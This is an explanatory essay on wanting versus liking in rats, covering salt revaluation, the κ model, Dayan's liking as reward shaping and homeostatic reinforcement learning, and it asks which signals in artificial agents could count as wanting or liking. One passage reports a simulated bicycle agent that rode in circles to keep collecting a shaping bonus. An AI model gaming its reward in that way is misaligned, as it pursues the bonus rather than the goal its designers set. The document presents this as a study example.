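Strong firing in one brain region doesn't prove that a cue attracts the animal. Mike Robinson (not the Terry Robinson of the addiction theory) and Kent Berridge therefore ran a version of the experiment with a cue that rats could approach, reported in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). A metal lever slid out of the wall before each squirt of salt. The 12 rats learned to turn away from it, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. When the lever first appeared after the salt-depleting injections, the rats approached it and were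 sniffing and nibbling it within seconds, even though salt that strong had always tasted disgusting to them.

Later that day, the experimenters again followed the lever with salt, which the rats now liked. The pleasant taste didn't make the lever any more attractive. After the rats' sodium returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, although their last taste of such strong salt had been pleasant. Both results are hard to explain if the lever's attraction comes from a stored record of how salt tasted before.

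The salt experiments separate wanting from stored value but not from liking, because salt deficiency made the rats like salt as well as want it. Over 80% of them made liking reactions near the end of the lever's appearances, before they had tasted any salt while deficient.

### Two cues before sugar

Zhang and colleagues describe another experiment in which wanting appeared to change while liking stayed the same. Rats learned that an early cue was followed by a late cue and then by sugar. The early cue carries the most information, because the rest is predictable once it appears. The late cue seems to trigger more wanting, since the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often while it was on. A neuron that signals prediction error should therefore fire most to the early cue, and a neuron that signals wanting should fire most to the late one.

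The experimenters sensitized some of the rats with repeated doses of amphetamine and waited a month before testing them. In untreated rats, neurons in the ventral pallidum mostly fired hardest to the early cue, as the prediction-error account requires. Sensitization shifted the firing toward the late cue. A dose of amphetamine just before the test did the same, and the two together had the largest effect. The shift appeared the first time the rats met the cues in their new condition, before they could have learned that the sugar had become any better. The neurons' response to the sugar itself did not change.

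Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation depends on rats wanting the late cue most. A separate experiment supports the more general claim that amphetamine strengthens the pull of cues. Rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pressed it in bursts whenever a sugar cue came on, and amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens made the bursts larger. Between cues, the rats pressed no more than usual, even though the drug was still active.

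### Adding the state of the body

Psychologists had described this pattern in words decades earlier. According to Berridge, Dalbir Bindra argued in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivating power of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that this power depends on the animal's current condition, so a food cue attracts a hungry animal much more than a full one.

Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into an equation. In standard reinforcement learning, the value of a cue is

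V(s) = r + γV(s′)

where r is the learned reward that belongs directly to the cue and V(s′) is the value of whatever state comes next. Zhang and colleagues leave these learned quantities alone, but adjust r by a factor κ (kappa) that represents the current state of the body and brain. The wanting that a cue triggers, written W here, is either

W(s) = κr + γV(s′)

or

W(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

The factor κ is positive and equals 1 when the animal is in the same condition as during training. Both formulas then give the ordinary value, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing and log 1 is 0. Hunger, salt deficiency or amphetamine raises κ above 1 for the relevant cues, and a full stomach lowers it below 1 for food.

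The multiplying formula fits the experiment with two cues. Suppose the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The late cue leads directly to the sugar, so its r is 1 and its W is κ. The early cue leads only to the late cue, so its r is 0 and its W is 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. Normally κ is 1, so the rat's wanting is 0.9 for the early cue and 1 for the late cue. If amphetamine raises κ to 2, wanting stays at 0.9 for the early cue and doubles to 2 for the late cue. The drug affects only the late cue because κ multiplies only the reward immediately ahead.

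But multiplication can't explain the salt experiment, since a negative number multiplied by a positive κ remains negative. Zhang and colleagues simulated a salt cue whose learned value settles at −1.3. If salt deficiency raises κ to 5, multiplication gives −6.5, and the rat should find the cue five times as repulsive as before. The adding formula, with natural logarithms, gives

−1.3 + log 5 = −1.3 + 1.61 = +0.31

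so the cue becomes mildly attractive. The sign changes where log κ equals 1.3, which is at κ = e^1.3, or about 3.67. A milder deficiency with κ = 2 gives −0.61, which makes the cue less repulsive but still unwanted.

The learned value stays at −1.3 throughout. When the rat's sodium recovers in the model, κ returns to 1 and the cue becomes repulsive again without any unlearning. In the real rats, the aversion to the cue only partly returned.

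### Why there were two formulas

Zhang and colleagues could have used multiplication alone by letting κ become negative, but that would reverse the order of an animal's preferences. For example, if three salt solutions have learned values of −0.5, −1 and −1.5, multiplying by −1 gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the most disgusting solution becomes the best. Animals often keep their order of preference when a whole group of tastes becomes better or worse. Adding log 5 to the original values preserves that order, giving 1.11, 0.61 and 0.11.

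Having two formulas is awkward, because the modeller has to know whether a cue will change sign before choosing between them. The adding formula also gives neutral cues too much pull. A tone that predicts nothing has an r of 0, so adding log 5 would give it a pull of 1.61, far more than the salt cue's 0.31. The rats' neurons showed no such effect. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each appetite its own κ, which applies only to cues for the matching reward. They leave open how the brain directs each κ to the right cues.

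Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, remove the need for a second formula. In their model, a salt solution is good in one respect, because it supplies sodium, and bad in another, because too much salt in the blood is dangerous. Each respect has its own learned reward and its own bodily factor:

W = κ_need × r_need + κ_excess × r_excess

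In the model, a moderately salty solution scores 0.5 for supplying sodium and 0 for danger, while a very salty one scores 1 and −1. The factor for avoiding excess stays at 2, while the factor for needing salt varies with the rat's condition.

| Need for salt (κ_need) | Wanting for the moderate solution | Wanting for the strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much salt already) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 (some deficiency) | 0.5 | −1 |
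| 3 (severe deficiency) | 1.5 | 1 |

When the rat is severely salt-deficient, the strong salt solution becomes attractive, but the rat still prefers the moderate one. The model produces this result using only multiplication and addition. Sugar meets a separate need, so a lack of salt doesn't change how attractive it is. The model assigns only zero values to a neutral tone, so the tone stays neutral.

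With these numbers, both solutions are worth 2 when the need for salt reaches 4, and beyond that the preference reverses and the rat should choose the stronger one. Smith and Read acknowledge this but say a living animal probably never gets so deficient. To test this, researchers would need to measure the need for salt independently, for instance from hormones in the blood. In both models, the modeller instead picks values of κ that produce the right behaviour.

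### Could the rat be looking ahead?

A rat might also revalue a cue by thinking about what it leads to. A model-free learner stores only how good or bad things have been, whereas a model-based learner also stores what leads to what. The model-based learner can infer that salt follows the tone and that salt would now be good, so it could change its behaviour at once.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats must be doing something of this kind. A stored value of −1.3 contains no information about why the tone is bad. The rats must also have learned that the tone means saltiness in particular, or salt deficiency could not change their response to it without changing their responses to the others. Dayan and Berridge accept that the κ model, which Berridge helped to devise, describes the result, but point out that it doesn't explain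 how the brain produces it.

To revalue a salt cue, a rat must predict the taste of salt and then treat that taste as good, even though all its memories of strong salt are bad. An inborn mechanism could supply that second step by making signs of salt attractive whenever sodium is low. This would be useful in the wild, where an animal short of salt may not have time to learn by trial and error. Dayan and Berridge cite evidence that rats still revalue salt cues after surgical removal of the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with planning. So revaluation may require only a simple prediction of the taste and an evolutionarily old circuit that responds to it.

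The instant change therefore rules out a purely stored value, but it doesn't show how far ahead the rat looks. In the experiment with two cues, if amphetamine doubled the worth of sugar for an animal that plans the whole sequence, the early cue's value should rise from 0.9 to 1.8 and the late cue's from 1 to 2. The recordings instead show a shift toward the late cue, as the κ model predicts. Zhang and colleagues compare their model to looking one step ahead. Dayan and Berridge also cite experiments in which a change in a reward's worth immediately affected cues paired with the reward, but had less effect on cues that predicted only another cue.

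Timing provides further evidence, because the rats on amphetamine pressed harder only while the sugar cue was on. An animal that had worked out that sugar is worth more would have no obvious reason to abandon that conclusion when the cue disappeared and reach it again when the cue returned. A planner also has no reason to nibble a metal lever, which isn't salty and had never produced salt when pressed.

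Rats often fail to revalue a reward when they have to choose an action to get it. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for sugar water and later gave them an aversion to it. The rats kept seeking the sugar water until they tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Drugs that block dopamine don't prevent this learning by retasting, but they do weaken cue-triggered wanting, which suggests that deliberate pursuit depends on a different system. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed another possibility, that the planning system can calculate the sugar water's new value but its estimate is uncertain, so an old habit controls the rat until a taste removes the uncertainty.

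Failure to revalue doesn't prove that an animal relies on stored values, either. Dayan and Berridge suggest that after long training, a rat may predict something like "tasty food" rather than a particular taste. If one food then becomes disgusting, the general prediction remains attractive. They propose distinguishing such a prediction from a stored value by supplying relevant information from another source. For example, someone walking through London might feel hungry at a smell of cooking without knowing what the dish is. A newspaper report that London street food is unhygienic could make the smell unappealing if it prompts a general prediction of food, but a stored value would stay the same until the person had a bad meal.

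People can revalue cues from information alone. In *Model-Free and Model-Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning*, participants startled and sweated more at a warning cue as soon as they learned that a strong shock would return, before receiving another. In two of the experiments their responses to a safe cue also rose, so part of the effect may have been general alarm.

An agent can even revalue instantly without predicting particular events. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, describe a learner that stores a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food and water, and trains each with its own prediction error. It then combines them according to its current needs:

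V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

Each weight m is the present need for one kind of reward. Suppose a cue has a stored value of 1 for salt and 0 for everything else. If the weight on salt changes from −1.3 to +0.3, the cue's total value immediately changes from −1.3 to +0.3. The learner doesn't have to plan or taste anything again, but something else must supply the right weight for a condition the learner has never been in. The basic model has the same difficulty with the two cues as a full planner, because a larger weight on sugar would raise the values of the early and late cues in proportion.

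The evidence best fits a mechanism that predicts only a short way ahead and depends on the state of the body. This combines the κ model's account of when wanting changes with Dayan and Berridge's point that the rat must predict a particular taste. No one has yet built a full model of how the brain implements this combination.

### Does dopamine signal prediction error?

The stored-value model's learning rule and its account of motivation both come from the prediction-error theory of dopamine. That theory still has a lot of support, but neuroscientists dispute how much of dopamine's activity it explains and whether dopamine causes the learning. A signal could closely resemble a prediction error without correcting the animal's estimates.

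Some of the evidence comes from salt-deficient rats that encountered the salt lever. A marker of recent activity rose more than fourfold in the region that contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons, while the deficiency alone produced no significant rise there. Dayan and Berridge infer that dopamine may reflect the lever's new value, which a prediction error computed from old stored values could not. But the marker shows only that cells in the region had been active, and the researchers did not measure dopamine release.

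*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* measured dopamine neurons more directly. Their activity fell below its normal level when rats tasted salt in their ordinary state, but after sodium depletion the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. This shows that dopamine responses depend on the body's needs, but it doesn't refute the prediction-error theory. Because the rats were tasting the salt, the reward r may have changed from bad to good, and the prediction error with it. The theory has more difficulty explaining responses to a cue for salt when the rats haven't tasted salt since being depleted.

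Millidge and colleagues point to findings that dopamine neurons also respond to movement and to sensory details of a stimulus, and that some prefer food while others prefer water. They reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey and found that some responded more to signals for banana and others more to signals for juice. They interpret this as several prediction errors, each for one kind of reward or a mixture of kinds, rather than a single general one. They regard the result as preliminary because it comes from so few neurons in a single animal.

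Some dopamine neurons also fire more at unexpected punishments, which a simple reward error signal should not do. Slower changes in dopamine may control how vigorously an animal acts. The evidence is strongest against the idea that all dopamine neurons only broadcast a single prediction error, though many could still carry prediction errors of some kind. This dispute does not affect the result from the salt-deficient rats, because they approached the lever before any new taste could have corrected a stored value.

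### A pull that changes without relearning

The salt experiments provide a way to distinguish wanting from a stored estimate of reward in any system that learns. Wanting is a pull that changes as soon as internal state changes, without relearning. An experimenter can test for it in an artificial agent by training the agent on a cue, putting it in a new internal state, and presenting the cue again without the outcome and with learning switched off. If the agent has wanting, its response should change the first time it meets the cue in the new state, and its responses to unrelated cues should stay the same.

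The internal state has to be new to the agent. For example, a robot that can read its battery level may head for its charging dock more readily when the battery is low. But it may have docked hundreds of times at every battery level and learned a separate value for each. Its behaviour would then change as soon as the battery ran down, but only because it was using a different stored estimate.

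## Liking as an early estimate of long-run worth

An agent can learn to pursue a reward without anything like a pleasure reaction. The robot needs only the number it receives on docking and the values it learns from that number. The models of wanting described so far don't explain why an animal should also have liking, especially liking that stays the same when dopamine changes.

Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, argues that animals need liking because the nutritional benefits of food arrive late. An animal's gut takes a long time to register how nourishing a meal was, and by then the animal has done many other things that might have produced the benefit. Engineers call this the temporal credit assignment problem, and it affects any learner whose rewards come long after the actions that earned them.

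Taste is available at once and usually a good guide, since most sweet things in nature contain sugar. Dayan proposes that liking is an early estimate of a food's long-run worth. The estimate starts to train the animal immediately, and signals from the gut later confirm or cancel it. Dayan compares it to a loan, which works well as long as it is repaid in time.

### An extra reward that cancels out

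Adding an early reward to the real one can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a numerical example. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains 1 every two steps. Without discounting, it will eventually collect more than the goal is worth.

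The slides present a solution from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a score φ (phi), called its potential, and rewards the agent for the change in score at each move:

F = φ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose three rooms form a loop and have scores of 0, 2 and 5, and an agent's reward for each move is the change in score. On a full lap from the first room, the agent earns 2, then 3, then −5, for a total of 0. If it instead received a fixed bonus of 2 for entering the middle room and 3 for entering the last, it would earn 5 on every lap, because returning to the first room would subtract nothing.

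If the agent discounts future rewards, the formula needs the discount factor too:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

With γ = 0.9, the three moves earn 1.8, 2.5 and −5. The agent multiplies the second amount by 0.9 and the third by 0.81, so the lap is worth 1.8 + 2.25 − 4.05, which is again 0.

The proof that this works for any task follows the same pattern. Over a whole path, the extra reward adds up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

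The two γφ(s₁) terms have opposite signs and cancel, as do all later pairs, leaving only −φ(s₀) and a final term that shrinks toward zero as the path gets longer. The added reward therefore changes the return of every policy starting from s₀ by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Without discounting, the task must end, and the final state should have a score of 0. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

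This method, potential-based shaping, helps because it leaves the agent with less to learn. If a state's true value is V and its score is φ, the shaped agent has to learn only the difference, V − φ, which is zero when the score equals the true value. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a shaped agent makes the same updates as an unshaped one that starts with the scores as its value estimates. A bad score therefore does no lasting harm if the agent keeps learning, though an agent that stops exploring too soon can be stuck with the error.

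### Three flavours

Dayan adds shaping to the prediction error, leaving out discounting for simplicity:

δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the food's nutritional worth, which the gut registers late, and φ is high from the first taste until digestion. Liking is the change in φ when the food reaches the tongue. Suppose a new food has a sweetness of 1 and a nutritional worth of 1. On tasting it, the animal has a prediction error of +1 and starts learning at once. At digestion, r is 1 but φ drops from 1 to 0, so the error is 0 and the animal doesn't count the same benefit twice. If the food has no nutritional worth, the error at digestion is −1, which cancels the earlier +1.

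In Dayan's proposal, liking is an input that helps the critic learn. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) contrasts this with an earlier proposal by Richard Holton and Berridge, in which liking is the critic and wanting is the actor.

Dayan simulated three flavours to show what happens when taste is misleading. One is very sweet but has no nutritional worth (φ = 2, r = 0), one is nutritious but not sweet (φ = 0, r = 2), and one is moderate in both respects (φ = 1, r = 1). In the simplest version of this example, the animal sees the food, tastes it and then digests it. With Dayan's learning rate of 0.4 and all values starting at 0, the value of seeing each food changes as follows.

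| Meals eaten | Sweet but empty | Moderate | Nutritious but unsweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.91 |
| Eventually | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At the first taste of the sweet, empty food, φ rises from 0 to 2, and the value of seeing the food rises by 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. Digestion then brings no reward and φ falls back to 0, so the error is −2 and the value of the taste drops to −0.8. At the second meal, the error on tasting is 2 − 0.8 − 0.8, or 0.4. From the third meal on, this error is negative, so the value of seeing the food gradually falls.

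The sweet food still tastes as good at the end, since φ is still 2, but the animal no longer wants it. The animal now most wants the unsweet food, which it has never liked. In Dayan's account, then, a lasting gap between wanting and liking results from the animal correcting for a misleading taste.

### Flavours and nutrients in real animals

Dayan knew of no experiment with these three flavours, so the curves are predictions. But researchers have often separated taste from nutrition by letting an animal drink one thing while a tube delivers another straight to its stomach. *Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats and mice drank one flavour while the tube delivered sugar and another while it delivered water. When later given a choice, the animals showed a 70–90% preference for the flavour paired with sugar. The method can also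 turn an inborn aversion to bitter or sour tastes into a strong preference.

Mice also respond to sweet drinks without calories much as Dayan's model predicts. Given a choice between sugar water and an equally sweet artificial drink, they take a day or more to prefer the sugar. Once they have learned the difference, they show the preference within two minutes. According to *Parallels and Overlap* (2018), mice that can't taste sweetness also learn to prefer sugar, but more slowly. This matches the slow start of the unsweet, nutritious flavour.

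In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* (2013), researchers imitated the late signal by activating a group of neurons in the hypothalamus while mice drank sucralose, a sweetener without usable calories. The mice's dopamine rose, and they came to prefer sucralose to sugar. Mice without these neurons no longer preferred sugar to sucralose.

These experiments measured preference, which is closer to wanting than to liking. Kevin Myers and Anthony Sclafani also recorded rats' facial reactions when they paired bitter and sour flavours with glucose delivered to the stomach. The rats came to accept and prefer the flavours, but their facial reactions to the tastes did not change. This is good evidence for Dayan's claim that the late signal can increase wanting without changing liking.

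If liking contributes to the prediction error, a sweetener without calories should also affect dopamine, even though dopamine doesn't produce the liking. Dayan cites an experiment by Luis Tellez and colleagues in which sucralose and sugar released the same amount of dopamine in the lower part of the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. But other laboratories disagree about which dopamine pathways carry the signal from the gut.

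The model treats r as the food's true worth, but the experiments also show that the gut's signal is itself only an estimate. Fructose has as many calories as glucose, yet delivering it to the stomach creates only a weak preference in rats and none in some strains of mice. A glucose-like molecule that the body can't use for energy does create a preference. So the gut's signal can be wrong too, and the model has no later signal to correct it.

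The learned preferences also last longer than they would in the three-stage example. Berthoud and colleagues report that the preferences resist fading after the sugar stops, but in the example the unsweet food would lose 95% of its value within ten meals if it stopped being nutritious. A lower learning rate would preserve the preference, but the animal would also acquire it more slowly, whereas real mice began to lick more within ten minutes of first getting sugar in the stomach.

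The timing is also difficult, because φ has to stay high until the gut responds. When Dayan made φ fade too early, the food's value rose quickly, dipped and then recovered. Animals are also poor at learning which food had which effect if they get nourishing and empty pellets less than two minutes apart.

Illness can also turn liking into disgust, even when the food didn't cause the illness. In the model, an occasional change to φ doesn't affect what the animal would eventually learn about the food, but the animal may avoid the food and never find out that it was harmless. Good nutrition affects liking much less than illness does, and mainly increases wanting.

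### Where the reward comes from

Dayan's example takes the value of nutrition as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the needs of the body. Each variable that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, has a current level h and an ideal level h*, its set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points:

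D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how much more a large shortage matters than a small one. If an outcome changes the body's state from H to H′, the reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H′)

Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, so that with a single need the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. If an animal is 5 units short of food and eats 2 units, its drive falls from 25 to 9, a reward of 16. If it is only 2 units short, the same meal gives a reward of 4. If it is already at its set point, the meal takes it 2 units over and gives a reward of −4. Satiation therefore follows from the definition of reward. One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. A drink that ends a 2-unit shortage of water gives a reward of 4 if the animal has no other need, but only about 0.3 if it is also 5 units short of food.

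Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal maximising this reward will also keep its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that it discounts the future. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives low. If γ were 1, only the drives at the start and end would matter, and an animal could go hungry for a week without losing any reward as long as it ate at the end.

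Because the reward feeds into ordinary reinforcement learning, an animal can also learn to act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. Rats that received alcohol every day after the same cue gradually learned to counteract the drop. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the κ model can't explain this, because κ depends on the body's present state and the rats were not cold.

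### Drives as shaping

Keramati and Gutkin, like Dayan, treat taste as an estimate of what food or water will do for the body. They cite a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. When the key put water in their mouths, they began pecking regularly, then slowed down as their thirst faded. When it put water directly into their stomachs, they never pecked regularly. But their thirst depended on the total amount of water, whichever way it arrived. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that reward depends on what an animal senses in its mouth and satiation on what reaches the body.

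This conclusion doesn't hold for sugar. Berthoud and colleagues describe mice that learned to lick an empty spout because licking delivered sugar to their stomachs. Dayan's version, in which the gut supplies its own reward signal, fits these mice better.

Dayan also suggests that drives might themselves be a form of shaping. The environment gives an animal no signal that food is good, so the external reward could be zero at all times. Evolution would have given animals an inborn φ that estimates something like expected lifetime from the state of the body. Eating when hungry would raise φ, and the rise would act as the reward. Taste would then be one shaping signal and the state of the body another.

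There is a mathematical difficulty with this idea. Strict shaping never changes which policy is best, so if there is no other reward, every policy is equally good and the animal has no reason to eat. Keramati and Gutkin's reward escapes this because it isn't quite strict shaping. If φ is −D, their reward equals

[γφ(H′) − φ(H)] + (1 − γ)φ(H′)

The part in square brackets is strict shaping, which speeds up learning without changing the goal. The other part is a small penalty at every step for being away from the set points. Only this penalty gives the animal something to aim for, so a drive can include shaping but can't consist entirely of it.

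Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating by adding a fixed bonus, T, for very tasty food. If the drive is the square of the shortage, each mouthful provides 1 unit and T is 4, the simulated animal behaves as if its set point were 2 units higher, so it keeps eating after it has had enough. The bonus works like the one for the bicycle, because the animal collects it with every mouthful and nothing is later subtracted. In Dayan's model, by contrast, sweetness can cause overeating only until the animal has learned what the food is worth.

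### Harmful pursuits and idle pleasures

Dayan's model explains why an animal might want something it doesn't like, as long as the thing is good for it. The shock rod is harder to explain, because the rats wanted something both painful and useless. In the model, φ and r would both be negative for the rod, so its value should become negative after a few shocks and stay there.

The laser seems to have amplified the rod's pull only while it was on. Once it was off, the rod lost its pull within a few shocks, faster than a strong learned value should fade. Warlow and colleagues also paired the laser with a wooden block, and the rats did not become attracted to it, as they should have if the laser had imitated the late signal the way the activated neurons did for sucralose. The κ model has a term that could produce this temporary amplification, but Dayan's model has none. Dayan acknowledges that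 some procedures make animals strongly want things they persistently dislike, and cites this experiment, but doesn't offer an explanation.

The model can explain more about addiction. If a drug triggers the late signal directly, r stays high however often the person takes it, and learning has no error to correct. Damage to the person's health or marriage would not affect learning unless it changed the same signal. This could explain why someone keeps drinking for years without pleasure. It wouldn't explain why wanting comes in bursts, or why it grows with repeated use if the signal stays the same.

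Pleasures that bring no later benefit pose a different problem for the model, which predicts that people and animals will stop wanting them. The evidence from food partly supports this prediction. Jeff Beeler and colleagues found that taste without nutrition doesn't sustain an animal's willingness to work for food. But people return to favourite pieces of music for decades, and it is unclear what later benefit could sustain their wanting.

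Dayan's answer, developed with Aenne Brielmann, is that art and music improve perception. Here φ measures how well a person's senses are prepared for what they are likely to encounter. Looking at a picture makes the visual system better at processing similar images, and it also makes the viewer expect to see more of them. The first effect rewards learning something new and the second rewards what is already easy to process, so the theory can explain the appeal of both novel and familiar art. But Dayan says it is less clear whether this case has any equivalent of wanting, so the theory doesn't yet explain why people choose to play the same record again.

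### Pleasure as the training signal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, treats pleasure as the evidence from which the brain learns value, whereas Dayan treats it as a provisional estimate that later evidence can overrule. In Byrnes's account, inborn circuits produce a signal he calls hedonic tone, and the brain learns to predict it. The motivational pull of a thought is a weighted average of the current hedonic tone and the learned prediction.

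The weights vary with the situation. When a thirsty person feels water on the tongue, hedonic tone dominates and the prediction moves toward it. When someone works on a math problem, the brain relies mostly on its predictions, and each prediction corrects the previous one, as in temporal difference learning without reward.

This allows wanting without liking. Byrnes gives the example of a cold person going upstairs for a sweater, though the climb isn't pleasant in itself. If the climb has a hedonic tone of −2, weighted 0.4, and the learned prediction is +3, weighted 0.6, the overall pull is −0.8 + 1.8 = +1, so the person goes.

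This view easily explains idle pleasures. A massage feels good because inborn circuits respond to it, and it stays attractive even if it brings no later benefit. One objection is that inborn circuits couldn't recognise something like an email from a close friend. Byrnes replies that they receive information from other parts of the brain that do learn. Byrnes considers the account tentative, and when publishing it estimated perhaps a 30% chance of finding it importantly wrong within a year or two.

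The shock rod is as hard for Byrnes to explain as for Dayan, since every shock should lower the learned prediction. The bitter drinks are more useful for comparing the two accounts. In Dayan's model, sugar in the stomach made the rats want the drink by raising its learned value, and nothing in the model would change their liking for the taste. In Byrnes's model, learned value ultimately comes from hedonic tone, so the sugar must have produced some hedonic tone that didn't show in the rats' faces. If so, facial reactions measure only part of what Byrnes means by pleasure.

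## Which part of an artificial agent could be wanting or liking

A reinforcement learning agent has no facial expressions to record or dopamine to block, so anyone who says it wants or likes something has to specify which signal they mean. Researchers have proposed several ways to match signals to wanting and liking, and each captures something true about animals. But resemblances are easy to find, so a match is useful only if an experiment could show it to be wrong. The animal experiments suggest three tests.

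### Three tests

- Independence: an experimenter can change the agent's pull toward a reward while the signal that registers the outcome stays the same, and can change the outcome signal while the pull stays the same.
- Immediate response: the pull toward a cue changes the first time the agent meets the cue in a new internal state, before any new learning, while its pull toward unrelated cues stays the same.
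- Persistence: pursuit continues or grows while the outcome signal falls, even though the agent keeps meeting the outcome and is able to learn from it.

The rats without dopamine passed the independence test, at least in one direction. A program can pass it easily, because an engineer can overwrite almost any number in memory without changing the others, so passing means little unless both signals still function afterward. The immediate-response test comes from the salt-deficient rats and separates wanting from a stored estimate. The persistence test comes from the shock rod and excludes agents that haven't yet adjusted to a change.

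An agent that passed only the independence test would have two separate functions, but its pull might still be nothing like incentive salience.

### Reward as liking

The most obvious pairing treats the reward as liking and the learned values or the policy as wanting. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) suggests a version of this. In it, the incoming reward r might trigger liking when it becomes conscious, the prediction error drives learning, and the agent's inclinations to act might trigger wanting, even when no new reward arrives and nothing is being learned.

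Tomasik chooses r over the prediction error because the two diverge in a trained animal, as they do in the trained robot when it docks. Dopamine spikes at the cue, but people know from experience that the main pleasure of food comes from eating it.

This pairing passes the independence test when learning is switched off. Cutting the power to the dock changes the reward but not the value of the hall, and an engineer could raise the value of the hall without changing the reward. If learning is on, however, any gap between reward and value is temporary.

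A less obvious weakness of the pairing is that reward has no natural zero. In a task that never ends, adding the same number c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value, where γ is the discount factor, and doesn't change how actions compare. Suppose an agent's rewards are 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9. If the designer subtracts 5 from each, the rewards become −5 and −4 and every value drops by 50, but the agent behaves exactly as before. Its better outcome now has a negative reward, yet nothing in its behaviour marks that outcome as unpleasant. A rat's licks and gapes, by contrast, are different reactions rather than different amounts of the same one.

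Liking happens inside the animal and depends on its condition. But in many artificial agents, the policy never receives the reward as an input. The training program uses the reward to adjust the policy and then discards the reward.

### A lever that stops paying

Suppose an agent has learned that pressing a lever is worth 1, and the experimenter then removes the reward. If learning is off, the value stays at 1 and the agent never stops pressing. If learning is on with a learning rate α of 0.1, each unrewarded press multiplies the value by 0.9, so after ten presses the value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

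When the agent stops depends on what else it could do. If another lever is worth 0.3, an agent that always takes the best option switches after 12 tries. If the only alternative is worth 0, it never switches, because the lever's value keeps shrinking without reaching 0. A penalty of 0.05 per press would then make it stop after 29 tries.

When the agent keeps pressing a dead lever with learning off, its behaviour looks more like a habit than wanting without liking. It is more rigid than the behaviour of Dickinson and Balleine's rats, which stopped seeking the spoiled sugar water once they had tasted it again, because no number of unrewarded presses can change the agent. If learning is on, the agent shows ordinary extinction, the gradual loss of a learned response that is no longer rewarded.

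Sensitized wanting would behave differently. Suppose the pull is the learned value multiplied by κ, Zhang and colleagues' factor for the state of the body and brain, and each try raises κ by 15%. The rate is invented, but it illustrates what the persistence test is meant to detect.

| Unrewarded tries | Value, learning off | Value, learning on | Pull, learning on and κ rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
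| 5 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.99 |

In the last column, the agent's estimate of the lever is as accurate as in the column before, but the pull still grows. If κ returned to 1 after ten tries, the pull would drop at once to 0.35. The rats at the shock rod showed roughly this pattern when the experimenters turned the laser off and on. Neither version of the ordinary agent shows it. The frozen version doesn't qualify for the persistence test because it can't learn, and the other version fails the test.

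### The critic as liking

Richard Holton and Berridge proposed in 2013 that liking works like a critic and wanting like an actor. The *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* describes the liking system as judging how good something is and the wanting system as adjusting the animal's behavior accordingly. This division explains how an animal that isn't hungry can learn that a food is good without going after it. On this account, addiction is also, in many cases, a malfunction of the wanting system alone.

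This pairing accounts for persistence better than one might expect. Suppose the actor gives each action a score, with 2 for pressing the lever and 0 for doing nothing. A common formula turns these scores into an 88% chance of pressing. After each press, the actor adds 0.05 times the prediction error to the lever's score. When the reward stops, the errors are −1, −0.9, −0.81 and so on, which add up to −10, so the score falls by at most 0.5, to 1.5. By then the critic's estimate has dropped to 0, but the actor still presses at least 82% of the time.

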